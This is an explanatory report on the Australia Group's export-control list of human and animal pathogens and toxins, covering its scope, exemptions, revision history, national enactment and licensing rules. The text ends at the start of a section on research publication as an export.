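# The Australia Group's List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins

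## What the list is and what it covers

The List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control covers viruses, bacteria, fungi and biological poisons for which the members of the Australia Group (AG) have agreed to require export licences. The AG is an informal arrangement of 42 countries and the European Union that aligns national export controls so that trade does not help anyone make chemical or biological weapons. Most of the listed agents are dual-use, meaning that hospitals, vaccine makers and veterinary laboratories work with the same agents that could be used in weapons. Exports are therefore licensed rather than banned. According to the Australia Group's *Background Paper*, governments refuse an export only where they are particularly concerned that it could be diverted to weapons.

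### Origins and legal standing

In early 1984 a United Nations team found that Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran. Iraq had bought at least some of the precursors, the chemicals used to make these weapons, through legitimate trade. Several countries responded with export controls, but each wrote its own, and the Australia Group's *History* records that attempts to get round the controls soon became apparent. Australia proposed that these countries meet to harmonise their controls. Fifteen of them met with the European Commission in Brussels in June 1985.

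The group added pathogens and toxins later, and accounts of the timing differ slightly. The background paper says the countries recognised the spread of biological weapons as a problem in 1990, and the Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance* says the group had extended its work to biology by that year. The AG's own history attributes the change to evidence from the early 1990s that dual-use materials had gone to biological weapons programmes. MP-IDSA's *Four Decades of the Australia Group*, from an Indian defence institute, cites UN inspectors' findings on Iraq's programme. The participants probably took up the subject around 1990 and wrote their lists of agents over the next few years, as the evidence came in.

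The arrangement has stayed informal. It has no charter, and the Australia Group's *Introduction* states that participants take on no legally binding obligations. They decide by consensus. The Australia Group's *Membership* page states that every participant must agree to admit a new country, and the Arms Control Association says the same rule governs all other decisions, so a single government can hold up a change to the list. Australia is the permanent chair and runs the secretariat. The participants hold a plenary once a year, normally in Paris.

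The controls are meant to impede the production of weapons, be practical to apply, and not interfere with legitimate trade. The first aim conflicts with the other two, and keeping that in mind makes much of the list's fine print easier to follow.

The AG's work builds on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty in force since 1975 that bans biological and toxin weapons. Article I forbids parties to develop, produce or stockpile them, and Article III obliges parties to prevent transfers that might help anyone else do so. The BWC bans agents by purpose and does not list them, which suits a treaty but gives a customs officer little help in judging a parcel of frozen vials. The AG's lists name specific agents, and the Australia Group's *Relationship with the CWC and the BWC* presents the lists as support for the treaty's aims.

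Some parties to the treaty disagree. According to the Arms Control Association, countries of the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing states, object that they have already legally renounced these weapons. They argue that an exporters' group conflicts with the BWC's promise of the fullest possible technical exchange for peaceful purposes. AG participants reply that their controls serve the treaty.

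UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, added a duty that applies whether or not a state has joined any agreement or group. States must refrain from supporting non-state actors who seek such weapons, according to the Australian Centre for Disease Control's *SSBA* (2026) fact sheet on international agreements. The Australia Group's *Activities* page adds that all states need export licensing like the AG's to comply. The resolution does not prescribe the AG's list, but a government without existing controls can adopt it ready-made. Many governments outside the AG do use it, according to the Australia Group (2026) in its chair's statement of 12 June.

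The list of human and animal pathogens and toxins is one of the Australia Group's five common control lists. The other four cover plant pathogens, dual-use biological equipment such as fermenters, chemical precursors, and chemical manufacturing equipment.

### The version of 27 March 2026

The Australia Group's current *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026) has 103 entries in force: 57 viruses, 22 bacteria, 22 toxins and 2 fungi. The numbering runs higher, to 58 for viruses and 24 for toxins, because the Group does not renumber the list when it deletes an entry. It deleted virus 27 in March 2026, toxin 4 (cholera toxin) in 2022 and toxin 17 in 2016.

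The PDF is the right source for checking these figures, because in July 2026 the AG's web page still displayed the *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* dated 21 November 2023. That older text still lists virus 27, lymphocytic choriomeningitis virus, uses "botulinum toxins" instead of "botulinum neurotoxins", and lacks a phrase on synthesized agents, discussed below. The chair's statement of June 2026 mentions updates to the common control lists without specifying them, and these may be the March changes.

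Some entries are obvious choices, such as variola virus, which causes smallpox, and *Bacillus anthracis*, which causes anthrax. Others, such as African swine fever virus and foot-and-mouth disease virus, threaten livestock more than people. The toxins come from many kinds of organism, including plants (ricin and abrin), moulds (T-2 toxin) and cone snails (conotoxins).

The count of 103 says little about how many distinct organisms need a licence, because the entries differ so much in breadth.

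| Breadth of entry | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole genus | Ebolavirus, "all members" | A newly discovered member falls under the entry at once |
| Species | *Bacillus anthracis* | All strains of the species, whatever their individual virulence |
| Subtype | Tick-borne encephalitis virus, Far Eastern subtype | Other subtypes fall outside the entry |
| Toxin-producing strains only | *Clostridium baratii* strains that make botulinum neurotoxin | Strains without the toxin fall outside |

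A few entries fit none of these rows neatly. The avian influenza entry covers only viruses of high pathogenicity, as defined by the world animal health body, the EU or national regulators, so its scope can change without any decision by the AG. The entry for *Escherichia coli* that produces Shiga toxin lists eight serogroups (varieties told apart by their surface molecules) and then adds all "other shiga toxin producing serogroups", so the eight are only examples.

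Narrow entries are usually meant to avoid restricting some ordinary activity. For *Clostridium perfringens*, the list covers only the types that produce epsilon toxin because, according to a footnote, food-testing laboratories ship other strains to one another as reference cultures. Controlling the whole species would have subjected routine quality checks to export licensing.

### When a listed agent needs a licence

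A name on the list is only half of the test. The other half is the form of the material, and three forms count:

- an isolated live culture of a pathogen, including a dormant or dried one;
- a preparation of a toxin that someone has isolated or extracted from any source;
- material, living material included, that someone has deliberately inoculated or contaminated with the agent.

The word "deliberately" limits what the third covers. Export controls apply to a cow that a laboratory infected with foot-and-mouth disease on purpose, but a cow that caught the disease in a field is a matter for animal-health law.

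The list covers agents regardless of their origin. Earlier versions covered agents that were "natural, enhanced or modified", and the March 2026 text adds "de novo synthesized", meaning built from scratch out of chemically made genetic material. A virus assembled in a laboratory would have been hard to exclude under the old wording, but the new wording covers it explicitly. The AG did not update a footnote at the end of the same PDF, which repeats the rule in the old wording, but the fuller version in the body is surely the intended one.

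Toxin entries also cover subunits, the component parts of a toxin molecule, even where a single part does little harm alone.

The list has three exemptions, the widest of which is for vaccines. A listed agent in the form of a vaccine is exempt if it is a pharmaceutical formulation meant to raise protective immunity in people or animals, and if a regulator in the country of manufacture or use has licensed it or authorised it for sale or clinical trials. Because trial authorisation is enough, a candidate vaccine can cross borders for testing well before it can be sold. A candidate still in laboratory work does not qualify.

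The second exemption is for medical products made from botulinum neurotoxins and conotoxins, both of which doctors use in treatment. The product must be a formulation designed for testing and human use in treating a medical condition, be pre-packaged as a clinical or medical product, and have a state authority's approval for marketing. Because a product must meet all three conditions, bulk toxin stays under control even when the buyer is a drug company. No other toxin on the list has an exemption of this kind.

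The toxin entries exclude immunotoxins, which are toxins or pieces of toxins joined to an antibody that carries them to a chosen type of cell. Researchers develop immunotoxins mainly to treat cancer.

### The warning list

A short annex to the main list, the warning list, covers five bacteria and two fungi. The United States Government's *Australia Group Common Control List Handbook* (2024), a guide for customs and licensing officials that is not an official AG text, separates it from the "core list". The two lists differ in practice because, according to the handbook's entries, none of the seven organisms has a counterpart in the EU's control list.

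The AG gives reasons for two of the seven entries. *Clostridium tetani*, the tetanus bacterium, lives in soil everywhere, so controlling its export is almost pointless, but past weapons programmes acquired it and the AG considers it "worthy of special caution". The second entry covers further *Clostridium* strains that produce botulinum neurotoxin. The AG states in a footnote that it intends to move such strains to the main list once they are identified.

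The two fungi, *Fusarium langsethiae* and *Fusarium sporotrichioides*, grow on badly stored grain, and both can produce T-2 toxin. The toxin is on the main list and needs a licence, while the fungi carry only a warning.

### Genetic elements and modified organisms

The list has a clause on genetic material because controls on live cultures and finished toxins alone would leave a large gap if anyone could freely ship the genes. The clause covers genetically modified organisms and "genetic elements", which include chromosomes, whole genomes, plasmids (small rings of DNA) and the vectors biologists use to carry a gene into a cell. The material can be natural, altered or chemically synthesized. Whether an item falls under the clause depends on where its genes come from.

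Any gene specific to a listed virus is controlled, with no test of whether the gene is harmful. The US handbook gives the example of a plasmid that carries the gene for a coat protein, part of the outer shell, of foot-and-mouth disease virus. The plasmid needs a licence even though a coat protein is only a small part of a virus and biologists study such genes in isolation to learn how the virus enters cells.

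A gene from a listed bacterium or fungus is covered only if it is specific to that organism and meets one of two further conditions. Either the gene or its products represent a significant hazard to human, animal or plant health, or the gene could "endow or enhance pathogenicity". A technical note defines that phrase to mean that inserting the sequence into another organism would be likely to make that organism more usable for deliberately causing disease or death. The note lists the relevant kinds of change, including changes to virulence, host range and resistance to medical treatment. The handbook gives the example of the two plasmids that carry the anthrax bacterium's virulence factors, both of which meet the test.

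The list contains no explanation of why viruses get the stricter rule. A plausible reason is genome size. Many viruses have only a dozen or so genes, nearly all involved in infection, whereas a bacterium has thousands, most of which serve routine cell functions. The AG defines neither "specific" nor "significant hazard", so exporters of bacterial genes cannot know whether the rule applies until someone makes a scientific judgement.

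For toxins, the clause covers anything that codes for a listed toxin or one of its subunits, whatever organism carries it. According to the handbook, when researchers insert a conotoxin gene into harmless laboratory *E. coli* to make the toxin without snails, both the plasmid and the resulting bacteria are controlled. The clause is straightforward to apply here because a conotoxin is a short protein with its own gene. But saxitoxin and several other listed toxins are not proteins. Cells build them in steps with a series of enzymes, so no single gene codes for them.

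The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the US agency that writes export rules for dual-use goods, faced this problem when it added four marine toxins to its regulations. One commenter asked whether the genes of a toxin's synthesis pathway would now need a licence too. The agency replied that the existing clause was clear enough and would cover any genes that became subject to control, but this leaves open which genes those are.

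#### Two later adjustments

In March 2022 the AG changed the wording on viruses. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that the earlier text on viral genetic elements referred only to the nucleic acid sequence. The revised clause also names any "translated product" specific to a listed virus, meaning the protein that a cell builds from a gene's instructions. The bureau calls this a clarification. Read literally, the clause still applies only to either an organism that contains such a protein or a genetic element that codes for one, so it does not cover a purified viral protein, though the wording could be plainer.

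The other adjustment loosens the rule. For *E. coli* that produces Shiga toxin, the clause applies only to sequences that code for the toxin or its subunits. These strains' other genes are exempt, even those that might otherwise have met the pathogenicity test.

#### Inactivated samples

One part of the clause affects routine public-health work. Laboratories often kill a pathogen with heat or chemicals before shipping it, to prevent infection, but its genetic material may remain intact. That material counts as a genetic element under the list if the method of inactivation is "intended or known" to help people isolate, copy, detect or identify the nucleic acids. The handbook gives the example of a blood sample treated for an Ebola test, which needs a licence because the treatment is meant to leave the viral RNA readable.

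The clause does not cover every dangerous organism. In 2016 an outbreak in the United States of *Elizabethkingia anophelis*, a soil bacterium normally harmless to people, killed 20 of the 65 people infected. The strain had acquired its dangerous traits through natural mutation. The handbook classes it as outside the clause because it had no gene from a listed agent and nobody had engineered it. A government could still stop a shipment under a catch-all control, which requires a licence for unlisted items when they may be intended for weapons.

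### Three parcels

Suppose a laboratory wants to send three items abroad. The first is a plasmid that carries a gene found only in Nipah virus. The plasmid needs a licence because it is a genetic element and Nipah virus is on the list. Evidence that the gene is harmless by itself would not change the classification.

The second is a gene from *Yersinia pestis*, the plague bacterium, that helps the cell digest a sugar. If related harmless bacteria have the same gene, it is not specific to the listed species and the list does not cover it. If it is specific, the laboratory must ask whether the gene is a significant hazard or could make another organism more dangerous. A harmless metabolic gene meets neither condition, so the list does not cover it. A live culture of *Y. pestis* with the same gene would need a licence, because the bacterium has its own entry.

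The third is a box of licensed yellow fever vaccine. The vaccine contains live, weakened yellow fever virus, which is still a strain of a listed virus. The vaccine exemption frees the box from control because a regulator has licensed the product. A flask of the same strain growing in the laboratory is still controlled because it is an isolated live culture and not yet a vaccine.

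## How agents are added, revised and removed

The answers for the three parcels apply only to the current text, which AG participants have changed many times since 2003. The AG publishes each change, but outsiders learn little about how the participants decided on it.

### From proposal to published list

A proposal comes from a participant or from one of the AG's groups of experts. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) describes the bodies that then handle it. National technical experts can discuss the science in a standing meeting on new technologies. Licensing and policy officials decide on the proposal by consensus in the Implementation Meeting, a body below the plenary. Their decisions on the control lists usually need no further approval. So when a government attributes a change to "the plenary", licensing officials who met that week probably made the decision, not the heads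 of delegation.

Participants also hold an intersessional meeting most years, recently in January or February. Between meetings, they can adopt changes by silent approval, which Brockmann calls a silence procedure. Governments have a set period in which to object, and if none does, the AG treats the change as agreed by consensus. A government with doubts therefore has to object before the deadline, whereas at a meeting it can withhold its agreement.

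According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of the February 2016 Australia Group (AG) Intersessional Decisions* (2016), officials met in Brussels on 2 February 2016 and recommended new names for two bacteria and five toxins. The AG adopted the recommendations by silent approval in April.

The AG decides by consensus, so there are no votes to publish. It also appears to publish no scores, minutes or record of failed proposals. The lack of a record of failed proposals matters most to outsiders, who cannot tell whether the participants rejected an unlisted agent or never discussed it.

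The chair issues a statement after each plenary, but recent statements describe list changes only in general terms. In July 2022, the Australia Group (2022) reported removing items "where they were no longer appropriate" but did not mention cholera toxin. The Australia Group (2023) reported new items without naming neosaxitoxin, and the Australia Group (2025) was no more specific. The Australia Group (2024) describes its approach to listing and removing items as transparent and publicly available, which is fair for the lists and the general criteria but not for individual decisions.

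The AG can be more open when it chooses. In February 2020 the Australia Group (2020) announced that it had listed precursors of Novichok, the type of nerve agent used in the 2018 Salisbury poisoning. The announcement came 22 days after the meeting that discussed them. Ordinary updates get less attention. Export Compliance Daily's *Australia Group Updates Export Control Lists, Talks Enforcement* (2024) noted that changes from the plenary of 3–7 June 2024 were still missing from the AG's website more than a week later.

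Most of the publicly stated reasons for changes therefore come from the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security often explains AG decisions in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, when it writes them into American rules. These explanations are useful, but they are one participant's account of what 43 participants agreed.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security has sometimes consulted the American public before the AG decided. The clearest case is automated peptide synthesizers, machines that build short proteins chemically. They belong on the AG's equipment list, but the worry was that they could make toxins on the pathogen list. To inform the AG's discussions, the bureau published a first notice in September 2022, which drew five comments, and a proposed rule in April 2023, which drew none. The AG agreed to the control in June 2024 (Bureau of Industry and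 Security, 2024).

Critics quoted by Brockmann consider such a pace too slow. They blame the need for consensus, meeting at most twice a year and a lack of high-level political support. Brockmann nevertheless finds that the AG has agreed on list changes more consistently than the other export control regimes, which cover nuclear, missile and conventional military technology. The AG's participants are politically closer to one another, and it is the only one of these regimes that does not include Russia.

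### The Factors for Consideration

The Australia Group publishes four Factors for Consideration, which guide decisions to list, change or remove an item. They apply to all five common control lists, so participants use the same four for a virus and for a chemical reactor:

1. **Past pursuit:** whether any actor has used, made, transferred, sought or acquired the item for chemical or biological weapons.
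2. **Potential:** whether the item has significant potential for any of those things.
3. **Effect of control:** whether a control would hinder the spread, development, production or use of such weapons, or could reasonably be expected to.
4. **Practicality:** whether governments could implement and enforce the control at reasonable economic and administrative cost.

The AG calls the factors "not prescriptive, restrictive or exhaustive". Participants may list an agent that does poorly on one of them, leave out an agent that does well on all four, or consider something else. The factors have no weights or thresholds, so "significant potential" is not tied to a lethal dose or a number of casualties. The AG also has no rule for cases in which the factors conflict.

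Past pursuit is an easy test to meet, since "any actor" includes terrorists as well as states and "sought" includes failed attempts. An agent that has met the test will always meet it, however little the agent matters today, so the case for removing it has to come from the other factors. Where past pursuit conflicts with those factors, placing the agent on the warning list is a compromise, as with the tetanus bacterium.

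Brockmann sees value in publishing the factors because it helps governments outside the AG understand changes, anticipate new ones and raise objections based on the same factors. That seems right, though because the factors are unweighted, they are more useful for explaining a decision afterwards than for predicting one.

### Cholera toxin

The removal of cholera toxin in July 2022 is the best-documented decision about the list because the Bureau of Industry and Security published the reasons for it. Those reasons fit the current version of the four factors well, although the bureau did not arrange them under the factors and the AG updated the factors in June 2024.

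Cholera toxin had not been the main focus of any biological weapons research programme, although one programme may have evaluated it.

The bureau rated the toxin's potential as low because the toxin does limited damage to cells compared with botulinum toxin, saxitoxin or ricin, and because it cannot pass from person to person. The first reason is much stronger. No toxin is contagious, so the second would apply equally to ricin, which remains on the list.

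The bureau did not expect removal to significantly affect the spread, development, production or use of biological weapons. This follows largely from the judgement about potential.

The control had become more burdensome since the toxin was first listed. At that time the toxin had no significant commercial or medical uses. Biomedical research with it has since grown considerably, and the bureau concluded that the burden on research and public health was no longer justified. This reasoning goes somewhat beyond the AG's practicality factor, which concerns the cost of implementing and enforcing a control. Participants either read that factor broadly or treated lost research as an additional consideration, which is allowed because the list of factors is not exhaustive.

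*Vibrio cholerae*, the bacterium that makes cholera toxin, stayed on the list after the toxin was removed. The two decisions are compatible because a live culture can multiply and cause an epidemic, while purified toxin cannot. The clause on genes for listed toxins no longer covers cholera toxin, but genes specific to *V. cholerae* are still subject to the hazard test for bacterial genes. The toxin's gene may well meet that test, in which case it needs a licence even though the toxin does not.

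The Australia Group had removed dengue virus from the list six years earlier, also because the control hindered medical work. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the aim in 2016 was to make it easier to export clinical samples, materials and technology for dengue vaccines. The Bureau did not argue that dengue was a poor weapon. It also expected no significant fall in licence applications, so either the control had obstructed little trade or it had discouraged people from applying.

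### Marine toxins and neosaxitoxin

At the plenary that removed cholera toxin, participants added four toxins from marine and freshwater organisms: brevetoxins, gonyautoxins, nodularins and palytoxin. The published case for adding them rests almost entirely on their potential for misuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that new methods and equipment had made these toxins easier to isolate and purify, and that someone could exploit the lack of controls for weapons purposes. It cited no past weapons programme. It also did not consider the burden on marine biologists or food-safety laboratories, although it had considered the burden on cholera researchers.

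The timing suggests that the United States pressed for this change. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* (2022) notice of 23 May proposed to control the four toxins unilaterally, and the AG adopted them as a common control about six weeks later. The notice drew two public comments, one of them mostly about patents on Covid vaccines.

The AG added neosaxitoxin, a close relative of saxitoxin, in 2023. American rules had expressly excluded it for years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) Implementing the Understandings Reached* (2004) limited the saxitoxin entry to saxitoxin alone. By 2023 the AG had concluded that neosaxitoxin could serve as a weapon in the same way as saxitoxin. The Bureau reports that the participants relied on its high toxicity in scientific models, its resistance to heat and the similarity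 of its symptoms to those of saxitoxin and gonyautoxins. Consistency was probably part of the motive too, because the AG had listed gonyautoxins in 2022 and would have found it hard to defend leaving out another potent toxin of the same family.

The published reasoning for removing cholera toxin covers risk, the benefit of control and the burden on science. For the five additions, it covers little except risk. Judging by the public record, adding an agent requires a weaker case than removing one, though the participants may have discussed the other factors in private.

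### Other revisions since 2003

The largest single expansion in this period came in June 2003, when the participants added 14 human pathogens. The Australia Group's *Strengthening Measures to Prevent the Spread of Weapons of Mass Destruction* linked the new measures to terrorists' efforts to acquire chemical and biological weapons as well as to state programmes. Yang reported in *Australia Group Adds 14 Pathogens to Control List* that the AG believed all 14 could become lethal weapons. Twelve were viruses that laboratories handle at the two highest levels of biosafety. The other two were toxin-producing bacteria, including the *E. coli* strain behind a 1993 outbreak at an American restaurant chain that hospitalised 125 people and killed three.

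The figure of 14 is a count of entries, and one entry can cover several organisms. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's listing, two of the twelve virus entries were groups named after diseases, which together contained seven viruses. Disease names make poor control entries because an exporter cannot be sure whether they cover an unnamed virus that causes the same illness. According to the bureau's *Implementation of a Decision Adopted Under the Australia Group*, the AG replaced both groups with ten named viruses by silent approval in November 2010. The bureau presented this as a clarification, but it also seems to have changed the coverage, since ten names replaced seven and two of the original seven, Flexal and Puumala viruses, are absent from the current list.

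Animal pathogens had their own list until the mid-2010s. Soon after the 2003 plenary, an intersessional decision added lumpy skin disease virus and African horse sickness virus to it. At the November 2013 intersessional, officials recommended merging it with the list of human agents. The AG later agreed by silent approval, creating the single list in use today. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of the Australia Group (AG) November 2013 Intersessional Decisions* (2015) confirms that the merger left the scope of the controls unchanged.

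Many revisions only update scientific names. The bacterium that causes parrot fever appears as *Chlamydia psittaci* in the 2004 American list. The entry later became *Chlamydophila psittaci*, and in 2016 the AG changed it back to follow current scientific usage. The list keeps the other name in brackets to help licensing officers whose paperwork uses it. In the same batch of changes, the AG renamed *Salmonella typhi* to *Salmonella enterica* subspecies *enterica* serovar Typhi, again keeping the old name in brackets.

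Small edits can change what an entry covers or make its coverage clearer. In 2016 the AG made "microcystin" and "conotoxin" plural to show that the entries include every variant. It also merged Shiga toxin and verotoxin into one entry, which left a gap at number 17 in the toxin list but did not lift any control. An earlier revision narrowed the entry for *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a livestock pathogen, to the subspecies and strains of most concern, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

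The 2023 plenary similarly clarified the entry for botulinum toxins. The AG had never specified whether it covered all botulinum toxins or only those that attack the nervous system. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that participants chose "botulinum neurotoxins" because these pose the greater risk of use in weapons. The Australia Group list of 21 November 2023 includes neosaxitoxin, from the same plenary, but keeps the old wording for botulinum toxins. Unless the bureau misdated the decision, the official list was still broader than what participants had agreed five months earlier.

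### The removal of March 2026

The most recent deletion is lymphocytic choriomeningitis virus, which rodents carry and which can cause meningitis in people. It had been on the list since at least early 2004. The Australia Group list of 27 March 2026 marks it only as removed, and neither the Group nor any participant appears to have published a reason.

How the AG approved the removal is also uncertain. The participants had met in Prague in January, and the Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment* (2026) is dated 12 March, which shows that the AG was reissuing other lists that month. Officials may have agreed to the removal in Prague, or recommended it there and left it to silent approval, as they did with the name changes of 2016.

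The most likely explanation resembles the one for cholera toxin. House mice carry the virus in much of the world, so an export control would do little to restrict access to it, and immunologists have long used it as a standard model of infection in mice. Both facts would favour removal under the AG's factors, but without a published reason this is a guess.

The Australia Group reported unspecified updates in June 2026, but it appears not to have issued a new version of the pathogen list since March. Its next intersessional meeting will be in Bratislava and its next plenary in Paris in mid-2027, though members could change the list by silent approval at any time between the two.

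## How the list becomes national law and how it differs from select-agent rules

The Australia Group's list binds exporters only once a government enacts it in national law. When the group removed lymphocytic choriomeningitis virus from the list in March 2026, the change did not by itself give any laboratory the right to export the virus freely. Each participant keeps "sovereign control" over licensing and enforcement, according to the group chair's statement of June 2026.

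### The same entries in three legal systems

The United States puts AG-listed agents in its Commerce Control List, the European Union in Annex I of its dual-use regulation, and Australia in its Defence and Strategic Goods List. All three use the same codes, so an exporter who knows the code in one list can find the matching entry in the others. Entry 1C351 covers human and animal pathogens and toxins, and entry 1C353 covers genetic elements and genetically modified organisms.

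The match is less close below that level. The Bureau of Industry and Security added neosaxitoxin to 1C351 as the twelfth toxin and moved all the later ones down a place, whereas the AG gave it the next free number, 24. The American entry also has a paragraph covering agents that the AG does not control, according to the Bureau's *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023).

### How long enactment takes

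In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security has to publish a rule before an AG decision takes effect. Four cases show how long that can take.

| AG decision | AG adoption | US rule | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourteen human pathogens added | June 2003 | 18 March 2004 | 9 months |
| Two disease-named virus groups replaced by ten named viruses | November 2010 | 12 September 2011 | 10 months |
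| Scope of a related entry, 1C991, clarified | June 2019 | 7 January 2021 | 19 months |
| Neosaxitoxin added | June 2023 | 23 December 2024 | 18 months |

The first two dates come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2004, 2011). The third case may have had lower priority because it concerns an entry for lower-risk products such as vaccines and test kits. The Bureau's June 2015 rule on the merger of the human and animal lists came 19 months after the November 2013 meeting, but the delay was shorter if counted from the later silent approval.

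Part of the delay arises because the Bureau of Industry and Security combines decisions from several AG meetings into one rule. Its December 2024 rule enacted decisions from four meetings, two in 2023 and two in 2024. The rule came 18 months after the AG agreed to control neosaxitoxin and six months after it agreed, in June 2024, to control peptide synthesizers. Until then, an American laboratory could ship neosaxitoxin without the licence that a laboratory in a country quicker to adopt the control already needed. When the AG removes an item, the delay means that exporters keep applying for licences the AG no longer considers necessary.

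Each year, the European Commission amends Annex I by a delegated regulation, a type of law that it can adopt itself unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) is dated 8 September 2025. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 14 November, after a two-month period for objections, and covered decisions that the export control regimes had made in 2024, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025). The EU therefore took between about 11 months and almost two years to implement a decision, depending on when in 2024 the regime had made it.

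Neither the United States nor the EU appears to have enacted the March 2026 removal yet. The US Bureau of Industry and Security seems to have published no rule on it. The EU's latest update took effect on 20 November 2026, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from the trade-software company AEB. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that this update reflects regime decisions of 2025. If the Commission keeps to its cycle, the virus will stay in Annex I until late 2027. Britain's amending regulations, due in force on 1 December 2026, also follow the 2025 reviews, according to a government notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

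### Governments outside the group

A government can enact the AG's list without joining the group. Singapore and the Philippines have adopted the AG's control lists and built advanced export control systems. Brockmann thinks either could declare adherence or apply for membership.

An adherent is a government outside the AG that has declared it will apply the AG's lists and guidelines. The AG created this status in 2014. The declaration is unilateral, so participants do not approve it or check compliance. Kazakhstan became the first adherent in 2015 and was the only one until Albania and Montenegro followed in 2025. Chile announced in 2022 that it intended to adhere, but it had not sent the formal notification by mid-2025.

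Brockmann gives several reasons why few countries have declared adherence. Some governments see it as second-class membership. Others believe that their laws on biosafety and treaty-listed chemicals already meet their international obligations, so the AG's guidelines would add little. The benefits are also unclear. Kazakhstan has received briefings on list changes and offers of help, but the AG does not describe these benefits on its website, and adherence does not lead automatically to membership. The number of adherents is a poor measure of the list's reach, since Singapore, for example, controls the same agents but has never declared adherence.

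### How a government decides on a licence

Enacting the list determines which exports need permission, and the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) set out how governments should decide whether to grant it. Like the list, the guidelines are a political commitment, but governments have turned parts of them into law. After the group adopted a version in June 2002, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that version's factors for assessing exports and its grounds for refusal into the American export regulations.

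If a veterinary institute orders a live culture of Rift Valley fever virus from a laboratory in a participating country, the licensing officer first looks at the parties, especially for any sign that they have been involved in weapons work or secret procurement. The officer next looks at the institute's country, including the capabilities and aims of its biological activities, how well its export controls work, and whether treaties such as the BWC apply to it. The officer then considers whether the stated use makes sense. A vaccine project is plausible at an institute that treats livestock, but the same order would be harder to explain if it came from a company with no animal work.

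The officer also considers whether the institute can store the virus securely, whether any government has refused it before, and whether it has ever diverted an earlier shipment. If a distributor handles the order, the officer checks whether it can supply an authenticated certificate that names the final user. The officer separately considers whether terrorists could get hold of the culture. The Australia Group calls this list of factors non-exhaustive and gives them no weights, as with its factors for listing agents.

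The grounds for refusal are narrower than the list of questions. A government should refuse if it judges, on "all available, persuasive information", that the item is intended for a chemical or biological weapons programme or for terrorism, or that there is a significant risk of diversion. A weak answer about storage may be evidence of a diversion risk, but it is not a ground for refusal by itself. "Significant" has no definition, so two governments can reach different decisions from the same file.

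Before approving the order, the exporting government should also deal with re-export. It can satisfy itself that the institute does not intend to send the virus on, satisfy itself that the institute's own government would control a re-export under the same guidelines, or obtain an assurance that nobody will pass the virus to a third country without the exporting government's consent. The second option gives governments outside the AG a practical reason to adopt the guidelines, because doing so makes exports to their laboratories easier to approve.

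#### Unlisted items

The guidelines also require a catch-all control. If the authorities tell an exporter that an item may be intended for chemical or biological weapons, the exporter needs a licence. If the exporter already knows of such a purpose, it must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. The catch-all control covers far more items than the list but applies in far fewer cases, because it depends on somebody having information about the buyer, whereas a listed agent needs a licence even when nobody suspects anything.

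#### Exports that another participant has refused

Participants follow a no-undercut policy so that a buyer refused by one of the 42 countries can't just turn to another. If one participant has refused an export, another must consult it before licensing an essentially identical export, unless the refusal has expired or been withdrawn. For pathogens and toxins, "essentially identical" means the same agent going to the same consignee.

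The policy requires consultation but not agreement, so the second government can still approve the sale. It does not cover refusals made under catch-all controls, and the Australia Group only encourages participants to share information about those. The group lists the policy among its additional provisions for participants, and adopting the guidelines does not commit an adherent to it.

### Lighter licensing between participants

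The guidelines apply to every transfer of a listed item, but governments may use "expedited licensing measures" for destinations with consistently excellent non-proliferation records. Until December 2023, the United States required a licence to export AG-listed pathogens and toxins to any country, including its closest allies. The Bureau of Industry and Security then went beyond expedited licensing and removed the requirement for exporting most of these agents, along with their genetic elements and the related technology, to AG members.

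In 2021 the bureau approved about 1,000 applications of this kind and refused none. It took this as evidence that the trade was low-risk and expected the change to eliminate about 1,000 applications a year. The lack of refusals is weak evidence on its own, because a licence requirement may also discourage questionable buyers from applying. The bureau's stronger argument is that every AG member has its own export controls, so an agent sent from Boston to Berlin still needs a German licence before it can leave the EU. American re-export rules also still apply to it.

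Ricin and saxitoxin are exceptions. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers both toxins, and the United States requires a licence to export them to any country, including Canada.

### An Australian permit for inactivated viruses

Australia handles routine trade with broad permits. On 15 May 2026, Defence Export Controls issued one to the Australian Centre for Disease Preparedness, a government laboratory in Geelong that sends reference material to animal-health laboratories abroad. The *Permit for the Export of Goods* allows multiple shipments until 14 May 2031.

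The goods include highly pathogenic avian influenza virus and Newcastle disease virus that the laboratory has inactivated with gamma radiation, as well as treated serum and diagnostic kits. None of them are live cultures, but the permit classifies them all under 1C353, the entry for genetic elements, because a killed virus can still contain readable genetic material. Similar items cover more than 20 other agents, including Nipah virus, Ebolavirus and rinderpest virus. One item covers primers and probes, the short pieces of DNA used in diagnostic tests, which the permit describes as non-hazardous and non-infectious.

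The permit names 46 destinations, including China, Pakistan and Syria as well as Britain and the United States, so Australia evidently gave more weight to the material and its recipients than to the destination country. Under the permit's conditions, the laboratory may ship only to the named consignees and end users and must keep its commercial records for five years. Sanctions law may require a second permit. The Defence Minister can revoke the permit if an export would harm Australia's security, defence or international relations, and recipients who want to pass the material on may need their own Australian permit.

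This system is tolerable for a diagnostic laboratory because one application covers five years of shipments. However, the application is 43 pages long, even though the material cannot infect anyone.

### When publishing research counts as an export

Export controls cover knowledge as well as the agents themselves. The guidelines apply to "intangible transfers", and national laws control the technology needed to develop or produce a listed agent. In 2011 the Dutch government applied this rule to a scientific paper.

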